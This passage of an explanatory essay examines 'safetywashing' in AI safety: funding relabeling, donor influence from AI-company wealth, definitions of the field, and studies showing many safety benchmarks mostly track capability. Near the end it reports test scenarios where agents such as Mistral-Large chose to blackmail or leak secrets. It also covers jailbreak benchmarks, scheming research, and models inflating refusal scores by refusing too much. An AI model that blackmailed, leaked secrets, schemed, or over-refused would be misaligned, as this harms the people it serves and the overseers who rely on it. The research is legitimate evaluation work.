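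Stricter funding is a defence against relabeling, but it tends to reward proposals that are easy to check. This favours applicants from well-known laboratories, who can offer publications and references, over people with unusual ideas and no institution, whom funders would have to take on trust.

### Outsiders and the safety label

Strict screening can also favour people the evaluators already know. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for his research team, said it was "so much easier" to deal with people he knew than with a stranger from the internet. The article described a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers, funders and company staff often share offices, friends and partners. It also discussed the influence of Coefficient Giving, which it disclosed is Transformer's main funder.

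Kidd benefited from such contacts. He says he would probably have found it hard to make the connections he needed to expand MATS without a workshop that Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, ran in the winter of 2021–22. Someone equally able who missed that workshop might have failed to expand a similar programme.

Keeping the field small doesn't guarantee good research either. Transformer quoted a paper that compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, to the flawed research on ape language of about 50 years ago. The paper observed that most of the scheming studies came from a small, close-knit group whose members already believed that extremely powerful AI might come soon, so they could easily read too much into their results. It didn't dismiss the risk. If the paper is right, outsiders would improve the field partly because they don't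 share the group's assumptions.

Many of those outsiders work in universities. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that most academics thought alignment "very fringe" until quite recently. It is now fashionable and attracts plenty of students. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that demand from students for advisers and from funders for people to fund had pushed some language-processing researchers into mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the steps a neural network takes to produce its answers.

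When academics start calling their work AI safety, this could be relabeling or recruitment, depending on whether the research changed. An academic who has studied the insides of language models for ten years, and now calls this mechanistic interpretability, has relabeled her work. But the work may be what a safety funder wants, and the new name helps the funder find it. A professor who shrinks neural networks for phones and now calls this safety research has also relabeled her work, but the funder gains nothing. When a third academic drops an old project to start one on how models deceive people, the field has recruited her, even if she switched entirely for the money.

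An academic's motive for relabeling her work is a poor guide to whether it is safety research in name only. Some language researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods, which suggests that universities were already doing some of this work under other names. In those cases, relabeling helps funders find relevant work they would have missed by searching only for the word "safety".

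Even so, genuine recruits may all choose the same research area. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers close to them. Google DeepMind had scaled back some of its own work on the subject shortly before Transformer's article appeared. Kidd hopes that a bigger field will be less prone to fashions if training programmes deliberately choose mentors who disagree with one another.

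### What supporters concede

Kidd acknowledged that he might be naive about how easily funders and training programmes can adjust their standards. He also accepted that if the field grows as much as he thinks it must, some people in it will do counterproductive work.

Kidd's earlier writing gives a reason to expect useful work to grow slowly. *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (Kidd, 2023) argued that the main shortage was of research leads, who choose a problem, explain why solving it would help, and direct others. Engineers and junior researchers are much easier to train. Kidd also thought that an organisation that outgrows its ability to manage research "dilutes" its vision, and he gave this as a reason for having more organisations instead of bigger ones, though each new organisation also needs a research lead.

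MATS also warned in 2023 that new donors might be swayed by "AI safety" projects that make AI easier to sell without making it less dangerous. It said it would keep selecting people motivated by the risk from AI until the field was larger and such projects had less opportunity.

Kidd's last resort, cutting funding to slow the field, has become harder. In early 2025 Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from one donor through Coefficient Giving, so that organisation could slow the field by itself. Now thousands of Anthropic employees have shares to give away, and they would have to agree to cut funding together. By the time they agreed, some of the people their money had attracted would have left other careers to join the field, as many did in 2022 before FTX collapsed.

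## The view that companies and donors do the relabeling that matters

Wentworth, Habryka and Kidd worry mainly about the people who ask for money. Other critics think AI companies and their newly rich employees can do more damage. Neither has to fool a grantmaker, since a company can describe its product development as safety work and its employees can later decide, as donors, what the rest of the field works on.

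### The history of "safetywashing"

Environmentalists call it greenwashing when a company makes itself look better for nature than it is. In 2022 Adam Scholl proposed an equivalent word for AI, "safetywashing", in a LessWrong post. He began with a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron keeps in southern California. Chevron reportedly spent little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it, though Scholl warned that the claim came from a book hostile to the company.

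Scholl's AI example was a new company that planned to train models to use every API in the world, which it called the "safest path to general intelligence". (An API is a set of commands that lets one program control another.) As he understood the argument, the work would collect feedback about what people want and let AI systems act on more of their wishes. He guessed that the project would do more harm than good, but he knew the company only from its website. He expected more claims like this as the field attracted money and attention. One reader remembered hearing the word among AI ethicists as early as 2018.

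A few months later, *Beware safety-washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed ways a company might safety-wash. The company could choose whichever theory of safety suits its business, or use "safety" to mean that a chatbot is unbiased and polite. It could also set up a safety team, show the team to journalists and give it little power. Safety-minded people might then work for a harmful company or give it money. A company that already gets credit for being safe also has less reason to make costly changes. The post included no measurements, and its author claimed no expertise.

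*Beware safety-washing* suggested outside certification as one remedy. A commenter on the post was cautious about this because of a study of the Fair Trade movement. When large companies joined Fair Trade, its standards seem to have weakened and weak certification schemes seem to have multiplied. The commenter still thought AI companies had to take part in decisions about safety.

Researchers have since applied the word to measurement. A 2024 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues used it for safety benchmarks whose scores mostly track models' general ability. *Safety Washing*, a 2026 paper that presents the term as new, uses it for evaluations that systematically overestimate how safe a language model is. Its abstract lists five mechanisms and doesn't mention anyone's motives. In all these uses, people present a company, product or result as safer, or more useful to safety, than it is.

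### Product development as alignment research

Scholl's example was a small start-up. In *What just happened?*, a former safety researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI accuses the leading companies of something similar on a much larger scale.

The essay discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, at length. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Alignment researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method and described it as a first step towards supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. It also made models much more useful as products. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of a small model with this training to those of a model more than 100 times its size.

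Another example is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a model browse the internet. The essayist remembers its leader, John Schulman, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. A member of the team later described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web". In its first paper, Anthropic described a general-purpose assistant as a laboratory for alignment research. But Anthropic had to build the assistant before studying it, and the essayist calls that assistant a predecessor of Claude.

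The essayist suspects that many of these people were mainly rationalizing what they already wanted to do, and that some deceived themselves as well as others, but doesn't claim to know who was sincere among those who wrote Anthropic's first paper. Nobody can check what would have happened if a researcher had done something else, so researchers can easily imagine an alternative that makes their own work look helpful. Some argued that faster progress now would use up the easy advances and make later progress slower and safer. The essayist objects that people used this argument for better algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness, until it could justify speeding up almost everything. The essayist also admits to joining OpenAI largely for money, prestige and closeness to power, and to once voting down a critical post for fear of alienating the company.

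This is one participant's account, although journalists' books support parts of it. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on good example conversations instead. The essayist doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. But if the account is right, these labels mattered far more than a bad grant, because ChatGPT helped bring many billions of dollars into AI development, while the hypothetical chatbot founder would waste $400,000.

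### Whether the charge requires intent

Scholl accepted that some offenders could be sincere. His example was hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels, which saves the hotel money. He guessed that the signs were mildly good for the environment, and he was sure that some of the people who put them up cared about it.

One of his readers described doing something similar. The reader had left a well-paid job to become a policy trainee working on AI in the European Parliament, with only a weak idea of how this would make AI safer. Most of the people they met in AI policy seemed to be making the same mistake, justifying their work by indirect benefits such as building the field or gaining influence.

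Commenters later argued about whether safety-washing requires intent while discussing six papers from Anthropic's fellows programme, two of which a critic had attacked. One defender thought at least four of the six were aimed at safety, and argued that safety-washing must be intentional, so "accidental safetywashing" makes no more sense than "accidental first-degree murder". An opponent answered that most greenwashing involves no conscious scheme. The opponent pointed to the billions of dollars at stake and compared the researchers to scientists at a tobacco company, who probably found ways to see their work as honest.

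Another defender knew several of the researchers and took the charge as a personal attack. This defender thought that if the papers were harmful, the simplest explanation was that the researchers had made a mistake. And if Anthropic's staff were deceiving the public, some of those who cared about safety would surely have quit and said so. The opponent replied that silence is weak evidence, because few people who saw FTX's recklessness spoke publicly either. The opponent added that Anthropic had asked people to sign agreements forbidding such criticism, though the company has said it doesn't plan to enforce them.

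The opponent then defined safety-washing in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's conscious thoughts, as research so skewed by the company's incentives that its errors tend to favour the company's income or reputation. This makes the charge testable in principle, but only across many decisions. If ten close calls were each equally likely to go either way, all ten would favour the company about one time in 1,000. Such a run would be suspicious, but it wouldn't prove that the incentives were responsible, because people who agreed with the company before they joined would produce the same run.

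Intent matters when a funder decides whether to trust someone again. It makes no difference to whether a paper reduces the risk from AI.

### How donors can narrow a field

In spring 2026 an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum extended this worry from companies to their employees' donations. The essayist borrowed the name "Moloch", the blogger Scott Alexander's term for competitive traps that lead everyone to an outcome nobody chose. He or she conceded that the comparison was loose and that the problem was closer to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over the bodies that oversee it. This can happen in four steps, none of which requires anyone to lie.

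First, donors support work that fits their view of the problem. Anthropic attracts people who think a careful company should build advanced AI, and they then spend years among colleagues who agree. Many will honestly conclude that the world mainly needs better technical research.

Second, Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofit organisations at Cornell University, said in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that "nonprofits tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is." A fundraising consultant also told the newspaper that charities that already knew the newly wealthy were best placed to benefit.

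Third, work that would embarrass or restrict the source of the money goes unfunded. Transformer said it was reasonable to suspect that groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would get little from sales of Anthropic stock. This can happen without anyone forbidding such grants, because each donor only has to find another project a little more convincing.

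Finally, the meaning of "AI safety" narrows. Suppose a field has ten groups, each with a budget of $1 million a year. Six do technical research, two test AI models for dangerous abilities, and two campaign for a halt. New donors then add $40 million, 90% of it for research and 10% for testing. The campaigners lose no money, but their share of the field's funding falls from 20% to 4%. If jobs follow money, a newcomer who used to meet three researchers for every campaigner now meets 21. The head of a campaign group might then hire engineers and start testing models. Her group's work has changed, so this isn't relabeling, but the term "AI safety" has come to mean the work that employees of an AI company like to fund.

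One commenter on the forum predicted in 2026 that Anthropic money would pay for large numbers of technical researchers who would never "rock the boat of the AI industry". The commenter thought these donors would assume that alignment is solvable within a few years, that building more capable AI helps to solve it, and that research reduces the danger more than regulation or protest does. A donor who rejected any of these assumptions might fund very different work.

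Transformer reported that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation that became Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, was an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson said that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, according to the Associated Press story on KSL.

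But there are other explanations for the missing grant. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, cannot legally fund election campaigns and can do little to support lobbying. Benjamin Todd wrote in January 2025 that it had also stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on digital minds, and organisations in the community around LessWrong. That list shows how one donor's preferences can cut off funding for whole categories of work, but it doesn't look like an attempt to protect Anthropic.

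### Replies

Individual donors want different things, and they can fund work that institutions can't. Coefficient Giving has asked for more funders to correct its "blind spots". It estimates that the projects it recommends to outside donors typically do two to five times as much good per dollar as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety, partly because Good Ventures is badly placed to fund them.

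Employees of AI companies already give money to politicians and groups that want to regulate those companies. According to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, Anthropic employees gave $186,000 to Alex Bores, the main author of New York's AI safety law, and more than $110,000 to Scott Wiener, who led the effort to pass California's. Mission Local reported that a Google DeepMind engineer gave $250,000 to Public First, a group that supports regulation.

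These gifts show that employees will pay for more than research. They are weaker evidence that employees are independent of Anthropic, which also supports Public First, so an employee who gives to Bores is agreeing with her employer. A large gift to PauseAI would be much better evidence, but none of these reported gifts went to a group that campaigns for a halt. It is too early to conclude that such gifts won't come, because most employees can't sell the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

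Anthropic puts tighter limits on its own money. It gave $20 million to Public First Action but barred the group from using it to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Anthropic's new Public Benefit Fund won't pay for lobbying or political giving, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. That restriction prevents Anthropic from using the Fund to lobby for itself, but it also excludes much of the work of anyone who wants the government to stop the company.

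Technical research may also deserve the money. If alignment is solvable and researchers are making progress, a donor with no connection to Anthropic would fund them too. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and a harsh critic of effective altruism, told Transformer he would be "very enthusiastic" about employees using their wealth to improve the industry they know best. A list of grants that favours research therefore can't show whether the donors were biased or right. Even if they are right about research, advocacy might still be the better use of the next dollar. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* supports pursuing alignment research but urges individuals to give to lobbying groups, because research groups already have plenty of money.

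Depending on a donor doesn't prove that an organisation is biased, either. The essayist who wrote about Moloch accepted that the people involved were sincere, and argued only that their funding could limit what they were able to say. When a drug company pays for the institute that evaluates its drugs, there is a problem even if the drugs work and the researchers are honest, because the institute might not survive reporting that the drugs had stopped working.

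This problem is more serious when donors are similar. Todd estimated in 2025 that many AI safety organisations got about 80% of their budgets from Good Ventures, so losing that one funder could close them. An organisation with 1,000 small donors can safely offend any one of them. But if they all own shares in the same company, work in the same offices and ask the same advisers where to give, a report that angers one may anger most.

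Anthropic's safety policy addresses part of the problem by requiring the outside bodies that review its safety claims to have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky, who led the writing of the policy, has noted that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits best suited to do these reviews. A nonprofit that relies on those donations might have to lay off staff if Anthropic's share price fell, even if it owned no shares itself. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Other groups' practices vary, and several prominent ones have published no policy on donations from AI company staff.

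The essayist made predictions that could partly settle the question by 2031. If the fear is justified, donations from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of the money for AI safety nonprofits, and nonprofits that recommend binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than the others. The essayist would admit to being wrong if more than half of the field's funding came from outside the industry and the field's research led to binding limits on Anthropic. That outcome is possible because governments and older foundations such as Hewlett and MacArthur have begun to fund this work.

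A further prediction was that METR would grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic unless it found money from governments or others outside the industry. This is a poor test because METR turns down some of the money its competitors can accept, so slower growth might only show that it had kept to its own rules.

### Why screening applicants doesn't solve this

Unlike adverse selection, donor preference can distort a field even when the donor knows exactly what every applicant plans to do.

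Testing the chatbot founder's benchmark would expose him, and an honest team with an excellent benchmark would rightly pass. But the test can't reveal that a campaign group never applied because it expected to be refused.

Hiring more reviewers could even strengthen donor preference. If Anthropic's new donors recruited 100 evaluators from among their friends and former colleagues, those evaluators would turn away many more pretenders, but they would probably also agree with one another and with the donors about which honest projects deserve money. Rules about donors don't help against pretenders. METR's policy protects its independence but doesn't stop the chatbot founder from applying for grants.

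Detecting donor preference requires looking at the whole field to see which kinds of work are getting a smaller share of the money, which groups have stopped asking for it, and whether any grantee has published something that cost its donors money. Funders rarely publish the applications they reject, and the Public Benefit Fund may not publish all its grants. Anthropic has promised to report on the Fund's activities, but the Fund is a company, so it does not have to file the public tax returns required of a private foundation.

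## Can safety research be told apart from capabilities research?

Anyone who accuses an applicant, a company or a donor of relabeling assumes there is a boundary between AI safety and other work. Some people draw that boundary based on a project's purpose, and others based on its measured effects.

### Definitions by aim

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a very broad definition: a project belongs to AI safety if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". Under this definition, research into biased hiring software or leaked personal data is AI safety just as much as research into human extinction. The definition excludes some ethical work on AI, such as a study of how AI could give citizens new forms of political representation, because that work aims to do good rather than to prevent harm.

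They use conceptual engineering, a method in which philosophers ask which version of a concept would best serve its purposes. They want a definition that explains what the field's best-known research has in common and that helps reduce harm when people use it.

They argue that only the aim of preventing harm connects a philosophical paper on whether intelligent agents would seek power with an engineering paper on detecting abnormal inputs. Small and large harms also share causes. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. They also argue that a field will prevent more harm by ranking every project on its expected benefit than by ruling some out beforehand.

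The argument about reducing harm is close to true by definition, because it assumes that someone can rank projects by how much harm they would reduce. There are too few grant evaluators to rank every project that might reduce any harm from AI. A narrow scope lets a funder set aside most applications after reading one page, which makes sense if the time saved is worth more than the good projects lost.

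Many people in the field use narrower definitions, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini collected examples. One study of the field described its members as interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". A group that included several prominent AI researchers defined the AI safety problem as the possibility that very advanced AI could threaten human survival or permanently disempower humanity. A 2021 paper by Dan Hendrycks and others took a middle position, covering all work that makes machine learning more beneficial but emphasising long-term and extreme risks.

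Some people worry that a broad AI safety field would neglect catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on catastrophes would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect it doesn't. Many donors to AI safety give because they believe this work does prevent the most harm.

A narrow definition also makes relabeling easier in one respect. Most technical work uses existing models, so it counts as preventing a future catastrophe only if its results will carry over to much more powerful systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that two papers could report similar experiments, with only one claiming that its results will carry over. Only that paper would meet the narrow definition, because of a paragraph in its introduction. The hypothetical professor who shrinks neural networks for phones added such a claim to her application. A broad definition gives her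 less reason to rewrite her application, but it also lets many more people apply using their existing descriptions of their work.

### Three projects

Suppose a team trains the vision system of a delivery van to recognise pedestrians in heavy snow. This is robustness to unusual inputs, a standard topic in AI safety. Under the broad definition, the work counts as safety research if the team wants fewer accidents, but not if it only wants to sell more vans, even though the experiments could be identical. Under the narrow definition, the team also has to explain how the method would help prevent a catastrophe. It might argue that people will use neural networks to score the actions of very capable AI systems, which could exploit any unusual input that the scoring network gets wrong.

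A different team uses RLHF to train a chatbot on human preferences. Under the broad definition, this is safety work if the goal is to prevent harmful answers, but not if the goal is only to make answers more useful. Under the narrow definition, it counts as safety only if RLHF's developers are right that the method is a first step towards supervising much more capable systems.

Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests clearly counts as safety research under the broad definition. Under the narrow one, training it to refuse to help someone make a pathogen counts, but training it to refuse to write racist insults doesn't, even though the same method could teach both refusals.

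With either definition, an evaluator has to trust the applicant's account of the aim or guess at it.

### Product safety and the "projection problem"

Sincere researchers can also be mistaken about what their work is for. In 2026 an essayist on the Effective Altruism Forum used the term "projection problem" for applying a research plan designed for superintelligent AI to current language models.

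The essayist thinks many people follow an argument whose steps each sound reasonable: the greatest danger comes from advanced AI, so the most important work is alignment, so researchers should align today's models as practice for later ones. But the researchers end up testing, attacking and monitoring current chatbots, which an AI company's own safety team would do anyway because the company needs a product it can sell. They still describe the work as reducing the risk of human extinction, and donors fund it on that basis.

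The essayist compares this to donors who worry about autonomous vehicles going out of control and pay researchers to make current vehicles safer. The research would be useful, but its main effect would be to make people buy autonomous vehicles sooner. In the same way, better-behaved chatbots attract more customers, whose money helps pay for more powerful models.

Nobody in this account is lying, so it is closest to the earlier case of honest disagreement. The researchers are doing AI safety under the broad definition, but under the narrow one their work may be safety research in name only, depending on whether their methods will still work on much more capable systems.

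The essay is an opinion piece and includes no count of the projects that fit its description. Its claim that companies will pay for product safety is only partly right. A company has good reason to fix faults that its customers notice, but less reason to pay for an independent test that might embarrass it or to publish a method that would help its competitors. Still, a grantmaker can ask whether a company would pay for a project anyway without judging anyone's sincerity.

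### Measuring general capability

Arguments about what a line of research will lead to are easy to invent. Someone can argue that robustness research is unnecessary because a superintelligent system wouldn't fall for simple tricks, or that it will always be necessary because attackers will get smarter too. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) listed pairs of arguments like this for several research areas and called them all dubious. They proposed checking whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests of how safe a model is, measure something other than general ability, which they said nobody had done systematically before.

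They began with 12 tests of general ability, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense puzzles. They collected scores for 27 base models, which have only learned to continue text, and 26 chat models, which have had further training to answer people. The calculation then had three steps:

1. They put the scores in a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This stopped tests with widely spread scores from dominating.
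2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. If *w* is the list of weights, *Bw* gives each model's capabilities score. Among the chat models, the scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. This one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results and 78.3% in the base models'.
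3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and again by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Correlations appear as percentages, so 78.7% means 0.787. With *n* models and no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)], where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks.

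MT-Bench, which is meant to measure how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with general ability. For 26 models, this means that a model's rank on MT-Bench typically differs from its rank on general ability by about five places (root mean square). CrowS-Pairs, a test for American social stereotypes, had a correlation of 28.5%, which gives a typical difference of nine places. Two unrelated rankings would differ by nearly 11. A model's general ability therefore predicts its rank on MT-Bench well but is a very weak predictor of its rank on CrowS-Pairs.

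The 12 capability tests correlated at 61.5% to 89.7% with the score built from them, so MT-Bench looks much like another capability test. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40% as low. But with only 26 models, the estimates are imprecise. Rough 95% intervals are 58% to 90% for MT-Bench and −12% to 61% for CrowS-Pairs. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the models as independent although eight of the 26 belong to one family, Qwen-1.5.

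### The results by area

The table gives the main results for chat models. Calibration and the image tests are compared with plain accuracy instead of the capabilities score.

| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Moral behaviour | MACHIAVELLI (harm and power-seeking in text games) | −49.9% |
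| | Sycophancy (repeating the user's opinion) | −66.8% |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
| | BBQ, questions with a clear answer | 76.8% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Supervising AI more capable than its supervisors | GPQA | 77.7% |
| | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Calibration (knowing how likely one is to be right) | Brier score | 95.5% |
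| | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Older tests of robustness to misleading text | ANLI | 81.5% |
| | AdvGLUE | 65.5% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals) | Three kinds of attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Images | Photographs that confuse classifiers | 97.9% |
| | Deliberately altered pictures | −41.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | Biology, chemistry, cybersecurity | −81.1% to −87.5% |

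Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measured general capability. For most of the benchmarks, they got similar results when they replaced each model's capabilities score with the amount of computation used to train it. A company could therefore train a bigger model, report a higher score on a benchmark that largely measures capability, and call it progress on safety.

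The three example projects differ in how strongly their results correlate with capability. The van team's snow pictures resemble the naturally confusing photographs, on which better image classifiers almost always do better. For training on human preferences, scores on both benchmarks correlate fairly strongly with capability. Resistance to jailbreaks, which is part of refusing harmful requests, doesn't improve with capability and may get slightly worse.

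Two measures of calibration can rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose model A is right 90% of the time but always reports 70% confidence, while model B is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence. B is perfectly calibrated, and A's confidence is off by 20 points. The Brier score, where lower is better, adds the square of this error to a second term that shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. In a simple two-outcome version, A scores 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 and B scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, so A looks better calibrated because it is right more often. RMS calibration error leaves out the second term and correctly ranks B as better calibrated.

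Hendrycks, who had the idea for the paper, had a stake in some of these results because he also helped create several of the benchmarks. Of these, ETHICS and the confusing photographs came out as measures of capability, while MACHIAVELLI and the weapons questions did not.

### What a correlation can and cannot show

A benchmark that correlates highly with capability doesn't isolate safety. Ren and colleagues also argue that if a property improves with capability, larger models will probably have it anyway, and safety researchers should work on something else. This is advice about the best use of extra effort, and it doesn't make the correlated work worthless. Suppose a new generation of models gives dangerous medical advice 1% of the time instead of 4%, but ten times as many people ask for medical advice. The number of dangerous answers would still grow two and a half times, even though the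 models had improved.

The correlation between capability and safety may not mean that capability improves safety. The richest developers can afford both the most capable models and the most safety training, so their models would lead both rankings even if capability did not improve safety.

The test also compares different models, while many research projects modify a single model. If a team improved one model's calibration without making it more accurate, the Brier score could be a fair measure of the improvement, despite its 95.5% correlation across models. Ren and colleagues accept this for the Brier score, but they don't trust people to keep making such careful comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular. Their example is the clear-answer half of BBQ, which its designers included only as a contrast to the ambiguous half but Google DeepMind reported as a safety result.

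None of this is evidence about anyone's motives. A sincere researcher and a cynical one who used TruthfulQA would get the same 81.2%.

A low correlation is harder to interpret. A benchmark that gave every model a random score would have a correlation of about zero but measure nothing. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is any good. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used their data to compare the low-correlation benchmarks with one another. Most were nearly unrelated, apart from the three jailbreak tests, which agreed closely. The correlations can't show whether the others measure several separate kinds of safety or whether some are mostly noise.

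Strongly negative correlations are a separate problem. Ren and colleagues say that the weapons tests are generally not prone to safety-washing, because bigger models score worse on them. But a correlation of −87.5% still means that the ranking almost entirely reflects capability, in reverse. A model can do well on such a test because it knows too little to help with a weapon. That ignorance does make the model safer, but the score doesn't show whether the developer did any safety work.

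### Newer measurements

The chat models in the 2024 study included Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5, which are now several generations old. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study of 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They dropped eight benchmarks that gave unreliable rankings or barely separated the better models, then tested whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank models in the same order.

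Safety benchmarks for bias, refusal and detecting unsafe content often had correlations near or below zero with other benchmarks of the same kind. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another, which supports the 2024 result. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative, so more capable models did worse.

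One question in BBQ, a test of bias, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that the accuracy score on BBQ was more closely related to tests of reasoning than to other tests of bias. Companies releasing new models often report that score as their only measure of bias.

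Refusal was a clear exception. Benchmarks that reward a model for refusing harmful requests ranked models in nearly the opposite order from those that reward it for answering harmless ones, so a developer can raise a refusal score by making the model refuse too much.

Desai and colleagues also found a problem that affects every study of this kind. Scores on benchmarks that use another language model as the judge tended to correlate with one another, whatever the benchmarks were meant to measure. In one analysis, sharing this format predicted the correlation much better than sharing a subject did. A safety test might therefore correlate weakly with capability only because it used an AI judge and the capability tests were multiple choice.

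In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that use tools and take actions, on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They ran each model only once per benchmark and called all their analyses exploratory. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe. Models' official R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. When the same answers were scored by the share of safe records correctly called safe, the correlation was only 0.16. A program that called every record unsafe would have got an official score of 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models.

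Small samples were another source of error. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. This looked like a trade-off, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from those 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

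AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the top score among the 18 models, and it was one of the weakest on GPQA's science questions. It may have refused the harmful tasks or tried and failed.

Some of their results suggest that safety can be separated from capability. In fictional scenarios where an AI agent could blackmail someone or leak secrets, Mistral-Large did so in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%, although o3-mini is much better at GPQA. The essayist who wrote about the projection problem argues that such scenarios mainly test whether a model can reason through them, but the gap between these two models suggests that they also show which choice a model tends to make. Across about 40 models, capability correlated at −0.16 with good behaviour in these scenarios and at 0.34 with resistance to jailbreaks. Models with similar capability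 differed considerably depending on which company made them, as one would expect if companies' training choices matter.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models will use dangerous abilities, likewise reported a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's Chatbot Arena rating. This is weaker evidence than it looks because Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of capability. They come from users' votes for the answer they prefer, and Ren and colleagues treated them as an alignment benchmark with a 62.1% correlation to capability.

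The general finding has held up. Some safety benchmarks mostly measure capability, and a benchmark's name is a poor guide to whether it does. Desai and colleagues got similar results when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately. The individual figures are much less reliable, because they change with the scoring rule and the choice of models. They can also go out of date. Ren and colleagues thought that some older robustness tests might once have measured something distinct from capability and had since become ordinary capability tests. A figure from 2024 may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

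A correlation is also only one check on a benchmark. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found technical and conceptual weaknesses in how they define and measure risk. It recommends borrowing established methods from risk management and measurement theory.

### Judging an unfinished project

Ren and colleagues list grant applications among the sources of safety-washing, but they didn't examine any applications. Their method requires many models' scores on finished benchmarks, and a grantmaker usually has only the applicant's plan.

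If the plan names an existing benchmark, the grantmaker can look up how closely scores on it track general capability. A team that promises to make AI safer by raising TruthfulQA scores should have to explain why the next generation of models wouldn't score higher without the grant, though it may have a good answer. The professor should be able to name a test of how easily people can inspect her smaller networks. If every test in her plan measures speed or accuracy, the research is the same as it was before she wrote the new introduction.

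If the project is to build a new benchmark, as the chatbot founder proposed, nobody can calculate its correlation with capability until the test questions exist. A funder could pay for a small pilot first. Desai and colleagues have published their data so that developers can compare a new benchmark with the old ones at fairly low cost. Running the new benchmark on a dozen models might show that it doesn't work at all, but it wouldn't settle whether scores correlate with capability. With 12 models, a measured correlation of zero is consistent with a true one anywhere between about −0.57 and 0.57. With 53 models, the range narrows to about −0.27 to 0.27, if the models are independent.

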